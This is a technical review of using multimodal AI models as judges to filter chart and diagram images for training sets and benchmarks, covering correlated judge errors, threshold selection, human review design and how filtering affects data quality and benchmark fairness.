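If a filter keeps only images that two judges both accept, a bad image has to get past both of them. The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If the judges accept bad images at rates $b_1$ and $b_2$, the share that both accept is

$$b_{12} = b_1 b_2 + \phi \sqrt{b_1(1-b_1)\,b_2(1-b_2)},$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and a higher value means that the judges tend to fail on the same images. The same formula works for good images.

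Gemini-3-Pro accepted 95.1% of the good edited charts and 36.0% of the bad ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90.7% and 30.4%. The table applies these rates to a pool of 700 good and 300 bad images.

| Filter | Good kept | Good dropped | Bad kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro alone | 666 | 34 | 108 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 635 | 65 | 91 | 87% |
| Both, unrelated errors | 604 | 96 | 33 | 95% |
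| Both, error correlation 0.39 | 621 | 79 | 59 | 91% |
| Both, error correlation 0.7 | 635 | 65 | 79 | 89% |

If the two judges' errors are unrelated, requiring both to accept an image removes more than two thirds of Gemini's false keeps but nearly triples its false rejects. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, using both judges is little better than using GPT-5.2 alone. Only the images that the first judge accepts go to the second, so the rule takes less than twice as many calls as one judge.

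Qwen and Kimi, the two judges that Periasami and colleagues used, are from different companies, but their errors seem far from independent. Their scores had a correlation of 0.936 with each other across 4,845 redrawn images, much higher than either judge's correlation with human ratings. If the 180 images with human ratings are typical, the parts of the two judges' scores that human ratings don't explain have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. This estimate may be too high, because the larger set seems to include about 500 failed programs that automatically got a 0. No study here directly measures how much multimodal judges' errors overlap when they filter images.

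The value of 0.39 in the table comes from text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, on items that 100 people had labelled. If $\bar{\phi}$ is the average error correlation between judges, $k$ judges are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. For these nine judges, that was 2.18. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

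Other studies also found that combining models helps less than their number suggests, though the size of the effect varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten text judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 were worth about two. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a weighted vote of 17 multimodal models answering questions about images was only 0.41 percentage points more accurate than the best model. On 2.5% of the questions, related models gave the same wrong answer and outvoted the best model, which was correct.

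Majority votes and averages therefore seem to offer little over one good judge, and adding weaker judges can make the result worse, as happened when Kumar and colleagues combined three judges. Requiring judges to agree is more useful because it makes the filter stricter, but a team could also do that by raising the threshold for one judge. To compare the two filters fairly, a team can set both to keep the same number of images and check which has higher precision on a human-rated sample.

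### Choosing the threshold from human ratings

A team can also use human ratings to choose the score threshold. Suppose it wants 90% filter precision. It draws 400 images at random from its pool, and careful reviewers accept 280 of them. The judge scores all 400 from 1 to 10.

| Threshold | Images kept | Accepted by reviewers | Precision | 95% confidence interval | Good images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
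| 6 | 300 | 246 | 82% | 77% to 86% | 88% |
| 7 | 240 | 209 | 87% | 82% to 91% | 75% |
| 8 | 160 | 146 | 91% | 86% to 95% | 52% |
| 9 | 80 | 76 | 95% | 88% to 98% | 27% |

A threshold of 8 is the lowest that meets the target in the sample, but the true precision could plausibly be as low as 86%. Even a threshold of 9 leaves some doubt, because only 80 images score that high. The team could rate another 80 random images that scored 9 or 10. If reviewers again accepted 76, the interval for precision would narrow to between 90% and 97%. Rating more images above the likely threshold is the most efficient way to measure precision. The team can use ratings below it to estimate how many good images the filter loses.

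Here, a threshold of 9 would discard nearly three quarters of the good images. The team could instead keep the 9s and 10s automatically and have people review the 7s and 8s, which make up 40% of the sample. For a pool of 100,000 figures at ten seconds each, this review would take about 111 hours, compared with 278 for reviewing every figure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* similarly flags uncertain cases for human review.

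The measured precision is also likely to be slightly too high if the team picks the threshold that looks best in the sample, since that threshold may have done best partly by chance. The risk grows if the team also tries several prompts and judges. The team can avoid this by choosing the threshold, prompt and judge on one half of the ratings and measuring precision on the other. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) similarly split the scores that Kumar and colleagues released, setting confidence thresholds on one part, choosing a target on another and testing the result on a third. In one case, the result held up in only three of ten such splits.

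Precision can also differ from one sample to another. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a text judge's verdicts with human labels on 292 ways of combining conflicting code. At a threshold of 0.5, every solution the judge accepted was good, though it missed 35% of the good ones. In a small separate sample, two of the 17 solutions it accepted were bad, which gives a precision of 88% with a confidence interval from about 66% to 97%. This result is too uncertain to show that the judge had become worse, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 100% precision in the first sample.

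The same ratings can correct an estimate of how many images in the pool are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the rates at which the judge recognises good and bad items. If a judge accepts a share $p$ of the pool, and accepts good images at rate $g$ and bad ones at rate $b$, the estimated share of good images is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p - b}{g - b}.$$

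In the earlier example, Gemini accepted 774 images, which would suggest that 77% of the pool is good. The formula gives the correct share, (0.774 − 0.360) / (0.951 − 0.360), or 70%, but it doesn't identify which of the 774 images are bad.

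## What does human review of the kept images add?

Human review can remove images that a filter wrongly kept, and it shows how common those errors were. When Huang and colleagues built SciFig-Bench, a set of method diagrams, reviewers rejected 413 (about 16%) of the 2,632 figures that two models had both approved.

The reviewers also checked visual quality and readability, which the models' prompt didn't mention, so some of the 413 removals may not be model errors. Because the paper doesn't break down the removals by reason, the models' error rate on the question they were asked could be anywhere from nearly zero to 16%.

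With one extra click, reviewers could record why they removed a figure, which would help the team choose a remedy. If most of the removed figures had tiny text, the team could add legibility to the prompt. If most of them contradicted the paper, the team would need a better judge.

It is also unclear which step caused the earlier cut from 5,570 papers to 2,632. According to the main text, it was the whole screening process, but according to an appendix, it was the models' check alone. The models therefore approved at least 47% of the figures they saw, and perhaps many more.

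### What the second reviewer adds

The two reviewers of each figure agreed 92% of the time. A third reviewer settled the other cases, about 211, by siding with one of them. A single reviewer would therefore have differed from the final verdict in about half of these cases, or roughly 105 figures (4% of the total). The team collected about 5,475 verdicts instead of 2,632 to change those decisions.

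That seems worthwhile for a benchmark, where each item counts towards every model's score, but not for a large training set. The second verdict also shows how consistent the reviewers are. Because most of the figures were good, reviewers would often agree by chance, so 92% agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds. Scott's pi, which corrects for chance, was between about 0.6 and 0.75, depending on how often the third reviewer chose to remove a figure. Some removals were clearly close calls, though the first two reviewers must have agreed on at least 202 of the 413.

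### Other ways to divide the work

Lin and colleagues also had people review a judge's selections when they built SciTikZ-Bench, a benchmark of scientific diagrams with code. Diagrams had to meet minimum scores from the judge to become candidates. Experts then checked that each image matched its code and corrected inconsistencies in the judge's work. The final benchmark has 611 diagrams: 161 easy, 369 medium and 81 hard.

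The paper doesn't say how many candidates the experts saw. If they saw 620, the judge's choices were nearly perfect, and if they saw 1,200, about half of its choices were unsuitable. The review presumably improved the benchmark either way, but other teams can't tell from it whether they could use the same floors without experts.

In *From Charts to Code*, people made both main cuts and no model scored the charts. Ten senior computer science students reduced about 6,300 charts to 3,000 by removing those that were ambiguous, too simple or of poor quality. Five experts in data visualisation then scored the remaining charts from 1 to 5 on the complexity of the data, the visual design and the code needed to draw them. The team kept charts with high scores and close agreement between raters, and two core researchers decided the disputed cases, leaving 719 charts.

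The experts were looking for difficult charts, so the 2,281 they dropped weren't necessarily bad. The students' task was closer to what a filter does. A multimodal judge might have been able to do it and leave the same 3,000 charts for the experts, but the team didn't test this. The team's record of the students' decisions would make a good test set for such a judge.

The share of charts kept also varied by source. About 11% of those from papers passed both rounds of selection, compared with a third of the 150 from ChartMimic, a benchmark whose charts had already been selected once.

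| Dataset | What people reviewed | Screening by a model | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFig-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | Diagrams with their text | Two judges | 2,632 | 2,219 | 16% |
| SciTikZ-Bench (Lin and colleagues) | Diagrams with their code | One judge with score floors | Not given | 611 | Unknown |
| *From Charts to Code*, students | Charts | None | About 6,300 | 3,000 | 52% |
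| *From Charts to Code*, experts | Charts | None | 3,000 | 719 | 76% |

### A faster check

Review is slow when a person has to compare an image with a long text. In *ChartCap*, Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) had models write detailed captions for 565,000 real charts and wanted people to verify the captions in the test set. Checking a caption directly against its chart took about 145 seconds, and they found a way to speed this up.

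Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code to redraw each chart from its caption alone. A reviewer then compared the new chart with the original, which took about 6 seconds per chart. At that speed, checking 68,000 captions takes 113 hours instead of 2,739. The reviewers kept 56,000 of the captions.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on 100 random pairs. Every caption it accepted was correct, and it accepted 90% of the correct ones. A caption with a mistake produces a chart that doesn't match, and a vague caption produces one that is too simple. But Claude can write faulty code from a good caption, and the reviewer then rejects the caption.

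If the 56,000 accepted captions were 90% of the correct ones, there were about 62,000 correct captions in total, so about 6,000 of the 12,000 rejected captions were also correct. The team could accept losing them because it had so many charts, but a team with only a few thousand might prefer to check the rejected captions directly.

The perfect precision is also uncertain because the test probably included only about nine wrong captions, since by the same calculation about 9% were wrong. A method that misses a quarter of all wrong captions would still have about an 8% chance of catching all nine. Some errors may also be hard to notice in six seconds, such as a maximum given as 0.72 instead of 0.74.

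The method checks captions, so it would help an image filter with only some criteria. A team that tests reproducibility by redrawing charts already has the original and redrawn versions to compare, which a person can do quickly. The redrawn chart is little help in judging readability, since its labels may be clear even if those in the original are illegible.

### The images that nobody reviews

A review of the kept images can't reveal false rejects, however careful it is. In SciFig-Bench, the steps before human review dropped 2,938 papers. If 200 of them had figures that the reviewers would have accepted, the filter would have kept 92% of the good figures. If 1,500 did, it would have kept only 60%. In both cases, the reviewers would have seen the same 2,632 figures and removed the same 413.

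Someone has to look at a sample of the dropped images to tell these cases apart. If reviewers examined a random 200 of the 2,938 and would have kept 40, they would estimate 588 false rejects, with a 95% confidence interval from about 440 to 770. The filter's recall would be between 74% and 83%. That range is precise enough to decide whether to loosen the filter, and finding it takes less than a tenth of the work of reviewing the kept figures.

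This check matters most for strict filters. If a team keeps 5,000 of 100,000 figures and 5% of the 95,000 it rejects are good, it loses 4,750 good figures, nearly as many as it keeps. The filter that Lin and colleagues used for their training data was much less strict. It kept 230,000 diagrams and rejected a little over 20,000, so even if a fifth of the rejections were mistakes, the team lost less than 2% of its good diagrams. The team's audit of its rejections suggests that the loss was smaller still.

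The sample is more useful if the team knows why each image failed. The prompt for SciFig-Bench required each model to add a one-sentence justification to its verdict. The team could use these justifications to group the rejections, and might find that one model often mistakes multi-panel diagrams for plots of results. The team could then fix the prompt and rerun only that group.

False rejects can also make a dataset less varied. If a filter drops half the good circuit diagrams and none of the good bar charts, every image in the finished set may be fine, but the set will contain too few circuit diagrams.

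### How many images to check

A random sample is often enough to estimate how many bad images a filter has kept. If a share $p$ of the kept images is faulty, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains no faulty images is

$$P(\text{no faults}) = (1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of the kept images are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 4.9% chance of containing no faults. A team that finds no faults in 300 images can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after a clean sample of $n$ images is about $3/n$, so 100 images give a limit of 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

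The limit rises if the reviewers find some faults.

| Faulty images in a sample of 300 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The size of the dataset hardly affects these percentages. A sample of 300 is about as informative for 230,000 images as for 5,000, although a 1% fault rate means 2,300 bad images in the larger set and 50 in the smaller one.

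Lin and colleagues also had people check the category labels, such as "flowchart", on a random 5% of their data, which would be about 11,500 diagrams. If those people had also marked whether each diagram was good enough to keep, the team could have estimated its filter's precision with a very small margin of error for little extra work.

A clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 1% only if reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only half, the limit is 2%. A team can measure the share they catch by adding some images with known faults to the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

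An overall sample can also miss a problem in a small group. In the diagram collection by Yue and colleagues, 27% of the figures kept on GPT-5.4's vote alone were wrong, but this group made up only 3% of the collection. A random sample of 300 would include about ten figures from this group, and perhaps three would be wrong. A team that suspects one type of image is worse than the rest should sample that type separately.

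Reviewing a sample shows how common faulty images are but doesn't identify the ones outside the sample. That may be acceptable for a large training set, because no single image decides the result. In a small benchmark, a few faulty items can change which model scores higher. SciTikZ-Bench has 611 diagrams, so a gap of one percentage point between two models is about six diagrams, while a 2% fault rate would mean about 12 faulty ones.

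A set of 611 diagrams is also small enough for people to review every item. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every diagram, the review takes about ten hours of work in total. One person would need more than 1,900 hours to review the 230,000 training diagrams at the same speed.

Lim and colleagues had people check every caption in the test set. For the rest, they relied on an inspection of 100 random examples from each step of their pipeline. The least accurate step, which extracted values and trends from the charts, was right on 94 of its 100. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 97%, so between about 14,000 and 64,000 of the roughly 509,000 captions outside the test set could contain an error from this step. Checking 1,000 examples would narrow that range to about a third of its width.

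### Should reviewers see the model's score?

Reviewers work differently if they see what the model decided. In *ViDR*, Shi, Jia and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to score AI-written research reports that contained figures, on five criteria, each from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. To validate the scores, three annotators looked at each report alongside GPT-5.2's score and explanation, and marked every score as reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable.

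| Criterion | Reasonable | Partially reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 77.1% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Visualisation quality | 64.6% | 26.0% | 9.4% |
| Use of source figures | 60.4% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| Average of all five | 69.2% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Shi and colleagues add the first two columns and report that 93.1% of the scores were acceptable. The percentages suggest there were only 96 verdicts per criterion, or 32 reports with three annotators each. The two criteria that involve figures did worse than informativeness, which fits the other evidence that visual quality is hard to judge.

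The larger problem is that a person can find more than one score reasonable. Someone who would have given a figure a 3 may not object to a 3.5 or a 4, especially next to a plausible explanation. If reviewers accepted any score within a point of their own, they would approve even most of the constant guesses for the conference figures that Deng and colleagues collected.

If reviewers score the images without seeing the judge's scores, the team can calculate the judge's error, its rank correlation with the reviewers, and the number of wrong decisions at the threshold. The team can't calculate any of these from approval rates. A team that still wants to show reviewers the scores could secretly raise or lower some of them by a point or two. If the reviewers approve the altered scores almost as often as the real ones, their approval is weak evidence that the real scores are accurate.

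There is also direct evidence that people adopt a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowd workers marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either listed under the excerpt or already highlighted among the answers. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

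Workers who saw the model's suggestions often accepted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers graded the same model against these labels, its measured performance also rose significantly because its suggestions had influenced the labels.

The suggestions didn't save time either. In the main experiment, workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 seconds with a list and 66 seconds with highlighted answers. Workers with suggestions were also asked how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain part of the increase. They generally felt they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. Schroeder and colleagues chose a subjective text task on which people often disagree, so the effect may be weaker for a question with a clear answer, such as whether an axis has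 a label. Whether a chart is readable enough to keep is more subjective.

This kind of influence would hide a filter's false keeps. Suppose that 16 of 100 kept images are bad, and that a reviewer who sees the word "pass" accepts the image without checking it 30% of the time. The reviewer would catch about 11 of the 16. The measured precision would be 89% instead of 84%, and five bad images would stay in the dataset. If the team used these labels to choose a threshold, it would probably set the threshold too low.

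Even if the score is hidden, reviewers who know that every image has passed a filter may expect good images. A simple solution is to mix kept and dropped images in random order and ask for a verdict on each, so that reviewers can't tell what the model decided. A single review of, say, 300 kept and 200 dropped images would then measure both false keeps and false rejects.

The model's verdict can still be useful after a person has made their own judgement, because people overlook things too. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, annotators saw the model's output only after judging for themselves, and an expert then reviewed cases where the two disagreed. In several of them, the model had correctly found something the annotator missed, such as a remark in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian, a clue that the speaker was vegetarian.

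The same procedure would work for images, but the expert should also review a random sample of the cases where the person and the model agreed, without knowing which cases were agreements and which were disagreements. If the expert reviews only disagreements, each correction changes a human label to match the model's, so measured agreement can only go up, and the expert never sees images that both got wrong.

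## Does filtering by model scores improve the resulting data?

Filtering clearly improves training data scraped from the web, where much of the pool is junk. There is less evidence for pools that are already fairly clean, and most of it comes from judges trained for the task rather than zero-shot ones. High agreement between a judge and people doesn't show that filtering helps, because a model may learn little from images people like and a lot from images they dislike.

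### Agreement and usefulness can come apart

The direct test is to train the same model on differently filtered data. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 on *DataComp*, which fixes the candidate pool, the training code and the amount of computation. They fine-tuned a multimodal model to score image-caption pairs out of 100, using example ratings from GPT-4 or GPT-4V. It had four criteria:

- **Match:** the caption describes the main content of the image.
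- **Object detail:** the caption gets details such as number, colour and position right.
- **Text quality:** the caption is fluent, grammatical and varied.
- **Added meaning:** the caption supplies facts that the image doesn't show, such as a person's job.

Each filter kept about the top 30% of 128 million pairs. The team trained a CLIP model on each filtered set and tested it on 38 classification and retrieval tasks. Separately, people rated how well images matched their captions in 100 pairs from other datasets.

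| Filter | Source of example ratings | Correlation with people | Average on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 25.8 |
| CLIP similarity | None | 0.16 | 32.8 |
| Match | GPT-4 | 0.45 | 33.4 |
| Match | GPT-4V | 0.33 | 34.2 |
| Object detail | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 34.2 |
| Object detail | GPT-4V | 0.37 | 33.7 |
| Text quality | GPT-4V | Not given | 30.9 |
| Added meaning | GPT-4V | Not given | 24.0 |

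CLIP similarity agreed least with people and gave a worse training set than the match and object-detail filters. But among the four filters, the one that agreed best with people gave the worst training set. Requiring a high score on both match and object detail gave the best result, 34.5. The filter for added meaning did worse than no filter at all. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the 38 tasks are image classification, where facts that aren't in the image don't help.

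The small gaps in this table don't mean much. With 100 rated pairs, two equally good judges could easily get correlations of 0.33 and 0.45. *DataComp* also gives a rough idea of the noise in training. On a pool ten times as large, averages stayed between 43.3 and 44.2 whether training used the whole pool or random subsets of 10% to 75% of it, so a difference of less than one point could be due to chance.

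Those random subsets also show that the gain from filtering came from which pairs the filter kept, not from the model seeing each pair more often in a smaller set. A random quarter of the larger pool scored 43.4, about the same as the whole pool at 43.7, while the top 30% by CLIP similarity scored 52.7. Wang and colleagues' object-detail filter reached 54.2 on this pool, compared with 52.9 for their CLIP baseline, so most of the improvement over unfiltered data was available without a multimodal judge.

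### Later trained filters

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, built a much smaller filter called UniFilter. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write captions for real images at four levels of quality: unrelated to the image, badly wrong, wrong in one detail, and correct with plenty of detail. They then trained a model with a half-billion-parameter language component to predict a caption's level. It can score about 130 items per second, roughly as fast as a CLIP filter.

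To test UniFilter, the team used it to select 30% of the same 128 million pairs and trained a multimodal model on them. The model averaged 31.3 on five sets of questions about images, compared with 28.7 when a strong CLIP-based filter selected the data and 30.4 with the best of the 2024 criteria, text quality. Text quality had worked less well than CLIP similarity for training a CLIP model, so a filter that suits one kind of training may not suit another.

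According to the paper's introduction, UniFilter beat the earlier filters on all five question sets, but in the paper's results it led on only four. The exception was TextVQA, which tests reading text in images and is the most relevant of the five to charts and diagrams. UniFilter scored 32.5 on it, and the 2024 text-quality filter scored 35.2.

UniFilter may also reward captions for length and detail as well as accuracy, because only the prompt for the top level called for a "comprehensive, detail-enriched" caption. Fluency alone wouldn't separate the four levels of caption, since Claude wrote nearly all of them. But it could separate the levels of documents that mix text and images, which UniFilter also scores, because the prompts for the lower levels called for writing errors. The top level of the training data included 4,000 image-caption pairs from existing datasets, which should reduce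 any preference for style a little. A team could check for a preference for longer captions by scoring the same images with short and long captions that are equally correct.

The compact judge in *Trust the Model* kept 3,500 of 20,000 pairs, and two of the measures used to evaluate the result are indirect. One is the average CLIP similarity between image and caption. A higher average shows that the judge and CLIP tend to agree, but CLIP's weaknesses are a main reason to use a judge. The other is perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the caption:

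$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the caption, and $P$ is the probability the language model gives each token $w_i$, given the tokens before it. Low perplexity usually means fluent text, but it can also mean bland text. A precise caption full of gene names and units would score badly. Neither measure shows whether a model would learn more from the 3,500 pairs than from 3,500 pairs chosen at random.

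### A zero-shot judge selecting training data

Periasami and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on a zero-shot judge. They used Qwen3.5-122B to choose training data for two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4-MM, which were learning to redraw images with code. Each small model produced its own training examples:

1. The model sees a source image and writes code that draws a copy.
2. The judge compares the copy with the source and gives it a score from 0 to 5, called $R_1$.
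3. The model sees its own copy and writes code to redraw it.
4. The judge compares this redrawn image with the copy and gives a score called $R_2$.
5. The team selects examples by their scores and trains the model on the copies and the code that drew them.

Each model made 20,000 attempts. The team compared five ways of selecting training examples from the attempts with two valid scores. Each method selected 1,271 examples for Qwen and 110 for Phi. The table shows the average score that the same judge gave on the 539 test images.

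| Training examples | Qwen: available | Qwen: test score | Phi: available | Phi: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 1.60 | None | 0.576 |
| All valid examples | 12,973 | 1.72 | 9,199 | 0.410 |
| $R_1$ below 4 | 9,753 | 1.70 | 8,536 | 0.635 |
| $R_1$ at least 4 | 3,220 | 1.86 | 663 | 0.630 |
| $R_1$ at least 4, $R_2$ at least as high as $R_1$ | 1,808 | 1.77 | 541 | 0.545 |
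| $R_1$ at least 4, $R_2$ lower than $R_1$ | 1,412 | 1.86 | 122 | 0.741 |

The threshold seems to have helped Qwen. Training on a random sample of valid examples raised the score by 0.13, and requiring an $R_1$ of at least 4 doubled that gain. Even the low-scoring examples gave some improvement. This makes sense because the model trained on the copy, not the source, and the code always matches the copy it produced, even when that copy looks little like the source. The filter was therefore selecting among correct examples, and probably favoured those that looked more like real figures.

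For Phi, the high-scoring examples were no better than the low-scoring ones. The score rose to 0.741 only with the added condition that the model did worse when redrawing its own copy. The team attributes this to the condition selecting images that the model can draw once but not reliably, which makes them useful practice.

The Phi results are too noisy to support a strong conclusion. About 93% of its valid examples had an $R_1$ below 4, so a random 110 of them would include about 102 of these. The "all valid" and "below 4" sets were therefore almost the same kind of data, yet they led to scores of 0.410 and 0.635, a gap larger than the gain from the best filter. The team trained on each set with one random seed and used only 12 held-out examples to choose which version of the Phi model to keep. By contrast, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026)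 trains each model from three random starts and reports the spread.

The training sets are the same size, so no filter has the advantage of supplying more data. But the comparison therefore doesn't account for how much data a strict filter discards. A team with 12,973 valid examples for Qwen could train on all of them, or on all 3,220 with a high $R_1$, instead of only the 1,271 left by the strictest filter. Either larger set might give better results. The experiment shows which small set is best, but it doesn't show whether discarding the other examples helps.

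Training a model on examples that one judge scored highly might raise its scores from that judge in particular. To check this, the team had two other judges score the models before and after training with the best filter. Qwen's score rose by 0.27 with the judge that chose the data and by 0.21 with each of the others. Phi's rose by 0.17 with the original judge, and by 0.17 and 0.19 with the others. Most of the improvement therefore wasn't specific to the original judge, though one of the two new judges was also a Qwen model.

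### Filtering or mixing?

The strongest evidence against relying on filters comes from *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project that collected 160 datasets containing 6 trillion tokens of text and images. The data consist of captioned images, documents that mix text and images, plain text, and instruction data (requests with answers). The benchmark lets researchers compare ways to filter, mix, format and sample the data, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to 52 tests.

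Their main finding is that how the data is mixed matters more than filtering for building a good training set. Instruction-heavy mixes improved more with scale than caption-heavy ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their best mix averaged 63.6% on 33 core tests, 5.4 percentage points more than with *FineVision*, the best earlier open dataset.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from 2023 and 2024. *DataComp* started with raw web data, where many captions have little to do with their images. The newer project started with existing datasets, whose creators had presumably already removed much of the junk. The benefit of filtering, like filter precision, depends on how many bad items the data contains.

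The finding is also about filtering in general, so it is only indirect evidence about zero-shot judges with a rubric. The paper's summary doesn't specify which filters performed worse than mixing or whether any of them was such a judge.

A data mix that produces a higher average score can still do worse on a particular task. The model card for mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, a smaller model from the same project, lists its training mix as 70% instruction data, 15% plain text, 10% captions and 5% mixed documents. The model averaged 51.7, compared with 50.6 for a model trained on *FineVision* with the same architecture and number of tokens. But the *FineVision* model scored higher on reading text and charts, 51.9 to 45.8, so a team building a chart model would probably have preferred *FineVision*.

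### What a filter removes besides faults

A filter can unintentionally change the mix of images in a dataset. The ChartCoder rubric, for example, would increase the share of plain charts, while *Knossos* told its judge to accept dense layouts that were still readable.

Several recent papers warn about this kind of loss. *DecoupleMix* (2026) criticises open data pipelines for relying on quality filters without systematically assessing difficulty and diversity. It scores whole datasets instead of single examples, then searches for a good mix. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes how the data-curation company DatologyAI tunes its filters to keep varied and rare but useful examples, even if this lowers average quality somewhat. DatologyAI sells curation, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Its pipeline also removes duplicates, changes the mix and adds synthetic data, so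 the results can't show how much the filters contribute.

*Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) instead selected 1,000 examples mainly for difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 74.5% on LiveXivTQA, a set of questions drawn from scientific papers, but fell by about two percentage points on each of VMCBench, OlympiadBench and Omni3DBench. The comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't separate the effect of choosing hard examples from the effect of training on any 1,000 examples.

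The training recipe came from NeurIPS's *DCVLR* (2025), a contest in selecting data for visual reasoning. The winning team's data gave 46.1% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for the baseline. But four of the eight ranked teams finished below the baseline, one by 18 percentage points. The results show that carefully chosen data can easily be worse than a simple alternative, but they don't isolate the effect of model scores because teams were free to select data in different ways.

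Before training, a team can check whether filtering has reduced variety by comparing pass rates for sparse and dense charts, with density estimated roughly by, for example, the number of text labels. For training sets, *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) offers a remedy: setting how often each concept appears during training, so that the filter doesn't determine it.

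### Benchmarks selected by a model

Losing difficult images also damages a benchmark, because it makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions about simple charts correctly, but one gets 60% right on dense charts and the other 40%. If half the charts are dense, the models score 75% and 65%. If a filter cuts the share of dense charts to 10%, they score 87% and 85%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 2.

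Filtering may also favour the judge when models are tested on the filtered data. Suppose a judge reads 800 of 1,000 good charts correctly and misreads the other 200. If it rejects 100 of those 200 as unreadable, 900 charts remain and its accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. Another model that also reads 80% of the charts correctly, but makes unrelated mistakes, still scores 80%. Models from the judge's family would probably share some of the advantage, since they are likely to misread the same charts. This can happen even if the judge lacks the bias towards its own output that some judges show when they score captions.

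Selection can also make the model look worse. If a team wants a hard benchmark and drops half of the 800 charts that the model reads correctly, the model reads 400 of the remaining 600 correctly, and its accuracy falls to 67%. The rival again stays at 80%, so it looks much better although the two were equally accurate on the full pool.

Neither effect seems to have been tested directly for image benchmarks. In their related rescoring, Periasami and colleagues tested whether gains from judge-selected training data held up under other judges, not whether a judge-selected test set favours the judge.

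Their test set avoids the problem because a person chose the images without seeing any model's output. The reviewer kept 539 of 600 candidates and rejected those that were blank, corrupted or otherwise impossible to reconstruct. The reviewer also rejected images dominated by unreadable fine print. Human selection can therefore remove difficult images too, but it doesn't obviously favour one model.

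SciTikZ-Bench and SciFig-Bench are at greater risk of favouring the judge model and models related to it, because people reviewed only images that models had already passed. To test for this, a team could sample the rejected images, pick out the good ones, and add them to a second version of the benchmark, weighted to match their share of the pool. If scores for the judge and related models drop more on the second version than other models' scores do, the original selection favoured them.
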